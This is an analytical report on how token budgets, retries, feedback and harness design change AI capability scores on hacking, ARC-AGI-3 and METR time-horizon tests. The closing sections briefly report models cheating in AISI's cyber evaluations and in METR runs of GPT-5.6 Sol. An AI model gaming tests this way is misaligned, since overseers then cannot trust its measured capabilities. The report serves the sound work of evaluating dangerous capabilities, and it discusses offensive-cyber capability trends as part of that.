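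For hacking, the whole curve of success against token budget gives better evidence. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that the institute and Irregular, a security company, had each run on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released in November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

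In those tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. That would be about 5.4 points per doubling, so each further gain of that size would require as many additional tokens as the whole budget so far. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that METR's results suggest such growth may not continue on all software tasks.

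*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, found that success on Cybench, another set of hacking tests, also rose with spending, but by very different amounts for different models. On a test of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. Testers therefore can't rank models by how many tokens they use, though this comparison between models doesn't show whether Opus would have scored higher with a larger budget.

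### Retries and fresh starts

Retries accounted for part of the gain from larger budgets, because every retry uses tokens. Averaged over runs with and without feedback, the best submission scored higher than the first by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. These figures overlap with the gains in the table above, so the two can't be added together.

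HealthBench scores rose 14.2 points with retries and only 0.3 with a larger budget. The answers are short, and most of the improvement from retries came within the first three submissions, so the retries probably fitted inside the typical budget. The two figures also use different scales. McFadyen and colleagues based the budget curve on the share of a doctor-written checklist that an answer met, but for retries they counted any answer that met at least 38% of the checklist as a success.

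Some of HealthBench's gain from retries may come from grading errors. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers, and its scores typically differed by about 24 percentage points from scores that two stronger models agreed on. It overrated answers about as often as it underrated them. The retry score uses the best submission, so among equally good answers it favours whichever one the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the errors cancel out over many submissions, but that is true only of an average. If the errors were independent, the best of three identical answers would score about 20 points too high. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the errors clustered on particular questions. The problem hardly affects Humanity's Last Exam, where the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

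Correctness feedback clearly raised the final success rate on Humanity's Last Exam and, to a lesser extent, on SWE-Bench Pro, where retries added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other benchmarks, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A model told that its answer is wrong has a reason to keep looking, and on Humanity's Last Exam, 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't work through the options. Models can still do this to some extent when the answer is a small whole number, which may explain part of the benefit.

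Evaluators can also split the same number of tokens across several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. Neither benchmark involves tools, so starting over uses few extra tokens. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to use many tokens exploring before it can attempt a solution. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget exceeded 23 million tokens.

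The newest models sometimes did worse when the researchers split the token budget into shorter runs, as GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did on FrontierMath. A tester who always uses many short runs because that worked well with older models could therefore underestimate the newer ones.

### What newer models do with a large budget

AISI concludes that newer models gain more from additional computing, and in these tests that holds for hacking, maths and command-line work. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rose with tokens once it had begun to solve tasks, then compared every pair of models. The newer model had the steeper curve in nearly all pairs on the capture-the-flag tasks, and in about 12 of 15 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath. The split was about even on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, as expected by chance, and only slightly favoured newer models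 on SWE-Bench Pro. The non-hacking results are based on six models.

The researchers then split the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes lucky single successes. Efficiency is the number of tokens a model writes before solving a task within its reach. Reliability is the share of runs in which the model solves such a task. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

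| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens needed, as a multiple of the oldest model's | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | 0.25 | +22 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | 0.67 | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | 0.51 | No clear change |
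| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | 0.81 | +10 points |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability, which describes the results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam well. But on the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed only a quarter as many tokens as the oldest, and 40% as many when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve. An attacker who pays by the token would therefore spend much less.

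A small token budget can hide progress because the tasks that only new models can solve tend to be hard, and hard tasks usually take more tokens. If the test stops at 2 million tokens, the newest model may fail all of these tasks and look little better than its predecessor. Progress also varies by task. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

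### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens that a task requires with the time it takes a skilled human. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, it took the cheapest successful run by any model. Tokens rose with human time according to a power law,

tokens = k × (human time)^α,

where k is a constant and α is roughly between 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If it is 0.7, the task needs five times as many.

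AISI's rule of thumb is much steeper. Under it, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A working week is about 40 hours, so even with α at 1 it should take 40 times the tokens of an hour-long task, but going from millions to billions suggests a factor of around a thousand. "Millions" and "billions" are broad enough that the two estimates could overlap, but too imprecise for setting a token budget.

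The true exponent may be higher than AISI's. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, finds that tasks that take humans ten times as long take models about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, which would make α about 1.2. AISI could also include only tasks that some model had solved within the budget. The long tasks that need the most tokens are the most likely to be missing, and their absence makes the line too flat.

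Whatever the exact exponent, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a test at 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI uses for its time horizons, every model would have appeared unable to carry out the attack. With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

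### A doubling time that depends on the budget

AISI's cyber time horizon is the estimated length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends.

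With 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best current models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend for models released over the past year becomes about 60% steeper. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model a year ago had a horizon of 15 minutes at the small budget and 30 minutes at the large one. At the small budget, the best horizon then doubled three times in a year, from 15 minutes to 2 hours, or once every 4 months. At the large budget, it doubled 4.8 times, from 30 minutes to 14 hours, or once every 2.5 months. The trend is 60% steeper at the large budget because the newer model gained more from the extra tokens.

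AISI calculated the 4.7-month doubling time from models since late 2024 and the 60% from those of a single year, so dividing 4.7 by 1.6 to get a doubling time of 2.9 months would be wrong. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the large budget and 67 to 91 days at the small one. AISI's text gives neither range, and both are well below 4.7 months, which is about 143 days. The shorter figures may describe only the past year's models, but they shouldn't replace AISI's published estimate.

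The 14-hour figure is unreliable. As of May, the longest task in AISI's collection took 12 hours, and only six took 8 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI said then that without this small limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate uses a statistical method that limits extreme values when a model hardly ever fails, so the result depends partly on how strongly the method limits them. The human completion times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

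Lyptus Research, an outside group, found a gain of similar size on tasks that were further from the limit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in the group's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. A fivefold increase in budget thus more than tripled the horizon. This supports AISI's claim that budgets strongly affect horizons, but it doesn't show whether they affect the trend.

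### How large a budget is enough

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation, which it would find by checking whether a model has stopped solving more tasks when given more computing. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 71 tasks with 10 million tokens, 46 with 20 million, and still 46 with 40 million. Failing a task at 10 million tokens would then be weak evidence that the model can't do it, and failing at 20 million would be stronger evidence.

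The budget would have to be set again for each model, because a limit at which last year's model had stopped improving may cut off this year's model halfway through a task. For the capture-the-flag tasks, nobody has yet found a large enough budget, since the success rates of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. A score could also stop rising because of the harness. If a model's summaries lose the information it needs, extra tokens won't help, but the score might rise again in a harness with better summaries.

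Irregular proposes a more economical guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, ten attempts with a limit of $1 each might cost $10 in total and produce one success, at $10 per success. With a limit of $5, seven might succeed at a total cost of $35, or $5 per success. With a limit of $20, an eighth might succeed, but the two with no chance of success would spend their full $20 each, raising the total to $80 and the cost per success back to $10. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their difficult tasks, and AISI suggests choosing a budget near the lowest point.

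That works as an estimate of what a thrifty criminal with many possible victims would spend, but in the example it misses the eighth success. A government that wants to get into one particular network will pay $20 or much more, so a tester concerned about governments should keep increasing the budget until reach stops rising.

The price of a single hacking run is not much of an obstacle for either side. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Costs grow when testers add longer tasks, more models and several harnesses. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks,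 such as maths and science questions, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%.

Testers could use those savings for longer runs, but they need to be careful when using the tool to measure dangerous abilities. If a model builds a working attack once in 200 attempts, a tester who stops after 20 failures will probably miss it. AISI's tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. AISI also wants to predict performance at high token budgets from runs with smaller budgets, but it doesn't yet have a tested method.

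### Who could reach these scores

McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound. They used one plain harness, without fine-tuning or more elaborate ways of searching for solutions. Someone who used these methods well could probably get more from the same models. But they credited a model's best submission, which not every user could identify.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a user who accepts the model's first answer would be right about 24% of the time. A user who can recognise the right answer when it appears would reach about 33%, and only a user who can also tell the model whether each answer is right would reach about 50%. The score with feedback therefore overstates the first user's accuracy by about 26 points.

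A user who can't check the answers could also take the model's last one. This would work well on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct solution once they had found it, but on HealthBench they often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. If this result holds up in larger tests, users without expertise could get closer to the best-submission score by paying for a second model to choose.

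AISI's scoring fits real use best in hacking. An intruder can usually tell whether a password works or a file has opened, so feedback on correctness is often available outside the test too. This makes the late successes on the capture-the-flag tasks more worrying than similar gains on exam questions. Those successes still need checking, because AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a longer run gives a model more time to find a shortcut.

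The Last Ones is also easier than most real attacks because the model begins with access to a small network that nobody is defending. More tokens let the model make more attempts, and on a defended network each extra attempt would give the defenders another chance to notice it. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges.

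## Two harnesses for one model on ARC-AGI-3

AISI changed the token budget and kept the same harness. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, did the reverse in September 2026. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same unpublished puzzle games, and the best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. The harnesses differ mainly in how much information the model can keep from one move to the next.

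### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little use. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

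Anyone can play and study the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and reserves another 55 for a competition. A public score can't substitute for a semi-private one, partly because developers can tailor software to games they have seen. ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes. For each level that it completes,

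level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the number a typical person needed on first playing the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets h at the median of the people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as this person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Reasoning is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

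A model could therefore score 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the typical person, or by playing some games perfectly and making no progress in the others, so the score is not the share of games it finished. A score of 100% is well above what most people achieve, since many testers don't finish every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

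At the benchmark's release, ARC Prize ran every model in the same generic harness, without tools. ARC Prize told each model in a five-sentence prompt that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The model could therefore leave itself notes. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general ability without help from software that people had designed for these particular games.

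ARC Prize had some evidence that scores obtained with such harnesses are misleading. It hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness.

ARC Prize concluded that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, which the second result supports. It also concluded that the format in which models received the games wasn't limiting their performance, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 97.1% score shows that a model could play one game well in that format with expert help, but an unaided model could still have lost most of its score because of the format.

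### Forgetting after every move

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in this harness, and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI traced much of the problem to two features of the harness.

The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model works through a problem in text that the user doesn't see, then writes a visible reply. Sol still had its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and observations behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

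The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. Most of the history was pictures of the game written out as text. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 pictures. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game. A model that took that many actions would lose the start of the level before it reached the end.

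OpenAI reran the public games through the Responses API, its interface for outside programmers, with two settings turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private text from one move to the next. Compaction replaces an overlong history with a summary, much as AISI's harness did in the token-budget study. OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

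With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

The squared scoring magnifies this gain. If Sol had finished the same levels with 41% fewer actions on each, its score would have risen by the same proportion as it actually did. In the six-level game, it also finished more levels. A model that loses its memory of what it has tried tends to repeat moves, and repeated moves sharply lower an ARC-AGI-3 score. The same loss of memory might lower the score less on a test that only counts finished tasks.

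The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. But the Opus 5 score, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), came from the semi-private games and the generic harness. Sol would have scored only about 22% on the semi-private games if the new settings had multiplied its score there by the same factor as on the public games.

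It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the public games as easier, and Sol's scores in the generic harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit that description. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games.

### The same test on unpublished games

OpenAI ran the July experiment itself, on games that anyone could study. ARC Prize avoided both weaknesses in September by running the test itself on the semi-private games, and the results are in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now calls its generic harness the Standard harness. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

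| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
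| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The better harness, the Provider Adapter, also cost 34% to 60% less at the same effort level. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses, and it used 49% fewer tokens on these with the Provider Adapter. These were probably the easier games, since Astra could solve them even in the Standard harness. All twelve runs in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

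Reasoning effort hardly affected Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the order of the six scores in the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance.

The 61.5-point difference in the bottom row is also hard to explain. If Astra really produced no private reasoning at that setting, the Provider Adapter had none to keep, and the difference must come from how the two harnesses handle the rest of the history. The table can't show which feature caused the difference, because the Provider Adapter turns on both at once.

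Scores in the Standard harness did not rise steadily with effort. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, a difference of nearly 18 points. Some of that may be chance, but the difference is large for 55 games. Even if every game earned either zero or full marks, the standard error of the difference would be only about 8 points.

One possible explanation is that Astra, with its private reasoning switched off, did more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may have moved that reasoning into private text, which the harness discards. ARC Prize found that Astra's visible notes were unusually precise and used its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. The Standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself, which matters less when the harness preserves its reasoning.

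OpenAI advertised the higher result. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's draft announcement to journalists gave 98.6% and the published one gave 99.99%. Those figures appear to correspond to ARC Prize's runs at maximum and high effort, in which case OpenAI switched to the best of six runs. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

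### Two questions and two interests

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every company's model. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and believes such a system should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, so testers should use the settings people actually use.

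OpenAI has an interest in the second view, which gives it a higher score, and its post recommends its newer API to programmers. But ARC Prize's own test supported OpenAI's factual claim that discarding reasoning and old moves was holding its models back.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of the argument when he replied to OpenAI in July. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general API settings that every customer can use. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies with different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and marks the harness used.

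The parity problem affects the Standard harness too. Every model gets the same interface, but a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older kind of API that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, part of the difference between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the interface.

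Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. The Next Web points out that the adapter relies on documented features that any programmer can call. Rivals can't run their own models with OpenAI's settings, which matters for ranking companies. But any paying customer can turn those settings on for Astra, which matters more for assessing how it could be misused.

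The Standard score measures how well a model plays in the same software as its competitors, when it has to choose what to write down. The Provider Adapter score measures how well it plays with the memory its developer built for it. Neither score by itself measures general intelligence. ARC Prize has always said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it declined to call Astra AGI because the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules.

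### Other harnesses

Claude Opus 5 also seems to do much better with other software. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, compared with the official 30.16%. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) lists 100% for an Nvidia harness that used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and 95.5% for an open harness that used Opus 5, but notes that both results are self-reported. Both also come from the public games, so some of the gain may come from tailoring that would not help on new games.

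Results on public games can transfer poorly to hidden ones. Banwait's own system, built on a small open model, averaged 59.4% in a single pass through the public games and scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games. The scores are not directly comparable, because the scoring formulas differ and the competition allows only nine hours on one graphics processor.

Besides memory, a harness can also get the input format wrong. Banwait tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game. When the level was given as a table of numbers, the model failed to complete it after 200 to 300 actions. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when given an image, and in 6 when it also had an analysis of the image and could run code. Banwait concludes that perception is the main obstacle, which contradicts ARC Prize's claim that the format wasn't limiting models. But the experiment was a single trial of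 one model on one level, and Sol made its large gain while still reading every frame as text, so perception can't be the whole problem for every model.

### What the lower score suggested

Several people drew conclusions from the low scores before anyone had questioned the harness. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of play by two models that had scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed the low scores to those errors. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% "scandalous" compared with human scores, which it put above 90%.

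The errors may have been real, and nobody has shown that the harness caused all of them. But METR's advice to read failed runs and separate spurious failures from real ones would not easily have caught this problem. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning looks like one that reasons badly, so the failure is harder to recognize as a bug than a cut-off prompt is. When OpenAI's staff read Sol's attempts, they first thought it was reasoning badly, and only then noticed that the harness was deleting its earlier reasoning.

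Although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous skill, a safety evaluator could use a test like it as a proxy for whether an agent can navigate an unfamiliar computer system. If the capability threshold were 80% and the evaluator required a 15-point safety margin, a measured score would have to stay below 65%. At maximum effort in the Standard harness, Astra scored 2.3 points below that limit, so the evaluator would have concluded that the model didn't need the stronger safeguards. An ordinary customer could have raised the score to 99.9% with two API settings, so the elicitation gap was at least 37.2 points even for someone with no skill at building harnesses.

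A larger budget would have been the wrong remedy, since the better runs cost less. The evaluator also could not have raised the reasoning effort, which was already at its maximum. The most direct check would have been to compare the test harness with the way the developer trains and deploys the model, and to run the test both ways if they differed. Outside testers depend on the developer for part of that information, and even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

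## Specialised harnesses and cheating in METR's time horizon

METR usually measures time horizons in two generic harnesses. Sceptics had argued that the same models must perform better in their developers' own coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, METR tested two models in both kinds of harness and found no clear advantage for the products. Four months later, it faced the opposite problem, a possible overestimate, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

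### From task results to a horizon

The suite that METR used for both tests has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempted the task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies mainly on expert estimates. A model attempts each task several times and either passes or fails each attempt. METR then fits the curve

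p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and h and β are constants fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model should pass 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 33% of the time on four-hour tasks.

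When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed another third. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of passing each two-hour task.

### Claude Code and Codex against generic harnesses

METR's simpler harness, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and take another. In its other harness, Triframe, an adviser agent works out a strategy before every action, several other agents propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then takes the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, but with a more sophisticated file-editing tool. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start other agents to search code or plan. Codex and Claude Code both use much more elaborate prompts than METR's harnesses,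 including instructions to keep to-do lists, and each developer has optimised its product for its own models.

METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, each in the generic harness that preliminary runs suggested was better for it. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. METR read the failed runs on tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the generic harness, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs and checked all of the new runs for cheating.

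METR compared the horizons using bootstrap samples, which estimate how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks METR chose from all those it could have written. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. In its standard procedure, METR draws the same number of families at random, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task in the same way. The resulting set of results is one bootstrap sample, and METR fits the curve again to each sample.

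Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of samples, close to an even split. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%, which somewhat favours Triframe. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires one harness to give the longer horizon in at least 97.5% of samples.

These results don't show that the harnesses are equally good. METR (2026) had estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in January, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when two harnesses attempt the same tasks, but a lot could remain. If the ratio between the two horizons were uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, an even split would be compatible with Claude Code's horizon being a third shorter than ReAct's or 50% longer. Such a test would miss a real 30% improvement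 about three times in four. METR appropriately concludes only that the products don't make "a huge difference" to the horizon for these two models.

An earlier test had a similar result. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its own harness and less than an hour in Codex. A simple harness with automatic compaction, one of the features that helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, also seemed to do worse than METR's. But METR didn't run the harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less time refining the one with compaction.

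The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5 gained about 25 points on SWE-Bench Pro from OpenAI's own harness. This need not contradict METR's result, because the Center's baseline was a plain command line, whereas Triframe already chooses among several proposed actions. SWE-Bench Pro also consists of software repairs, which are closer to the everyday work programmers give Codex than many of METR's tasks are.

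### Products that expect a user

The failed runs suggest why a popular product might not help in METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report to a user who wasn't there, offering to do more if the user wanted. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. Another task allowed a limited number of queries to a function, and in several runs Opus 4.5 wasted most of them on an automated script that didn't print the results.

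A user could have accepted GPT-5's offer or told Opus 4.5 to try another approach. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work often, whereas its own agents get no human input. It also acknowledges that its versions of the products were "rough around the edges", and that prompts telling the agents not to give up early might have improved them moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might also make better use of Codex, though METR doubts that its horizon would be more than twice as long.

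AI coding became far more useful in 2025, and many programmers gave Claude Code and Codex much of the credit. Some described November 2025, when Opus 4.5 and a major Claude Code update came out, as a step change. Critics argued that if these programmers were right, METR's chart, which is based on generic harnesses, must understate what the best systems can do. METR replies that it has tested Claude Code and Codex several times since April 2025 without seeing major improvements. Its February comparison included Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the combination that had impressed the critics.

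Both sides could be right, because a harness that makes it easy for a programmer to review and redirect an agent can save hours of work without helping the agent finish a task alone. METR's results are good evidence about agents that work unattended, which matter most for the automation of AI research. They are weaker evidence about misuse, because a criminal can also correct the agent as it works.

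### Why a larger budget added so little

METR originally gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in each harness. With Claude Code, its success rate had not clearly levelled off at that budget, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens. The preliminary horizon barely changed. This seems hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that a larger budget raised the hacking horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14.

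Much of the difference comes from the starting budgets. AISI measured its increase from 2.5 million tokens, so it includes a range of smaller budgets that METR's comparison leaves out. METR had seen the same pattern with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had 32 million tokens per attempt but improved only modestly after the first 5 million.

Whether a larger budget helps also depends on the task. AISI told its models whether their answers to the capture-the-flag tasks were correct, so additional attempts had a good chance of succeeding. METR's agents normally have to decide for themselves when to submit. A larger budget would not have stopped the Claude Code agent from submitting a poor solution at step four.

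Newer models explain some of the difference, since AISI's largest gains came from models released after Opus 4.5. But AISI had found that models from November 2025 made good use of very large token budgets on hacking tasks, so the age of the model can't be the whole explanation. METR's check is also a single preliminary estimate for one model in one harness, with the same wide uncertainty as its other horizon estimates. It makes it unlikely that Claude Code would have shown a dramatic advantage with more tokens, but it provides little evidence about hacking.

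METR notes, in a discussion of capability metrics, that someone who expects to work for a week will use a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a day. Cutting off a 32-million-token run at 8 million may therefore give a different result from setting a limit of 8 million at the start. METR's Claude Code test avoided this problem because it was a fresh run and the harness showed the model how many tokens it had left.

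### The limits of the task suite

When METR released this suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took 8 hours or more, and it had human completion times for 5 of those. None took more than 30 hours. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of its expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest listed times are probably too high on average, because overestimation put some of those tasks at the top of the list. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

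A few tasks can also change a strong model's horizon by hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Without the 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes the model's high scores on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

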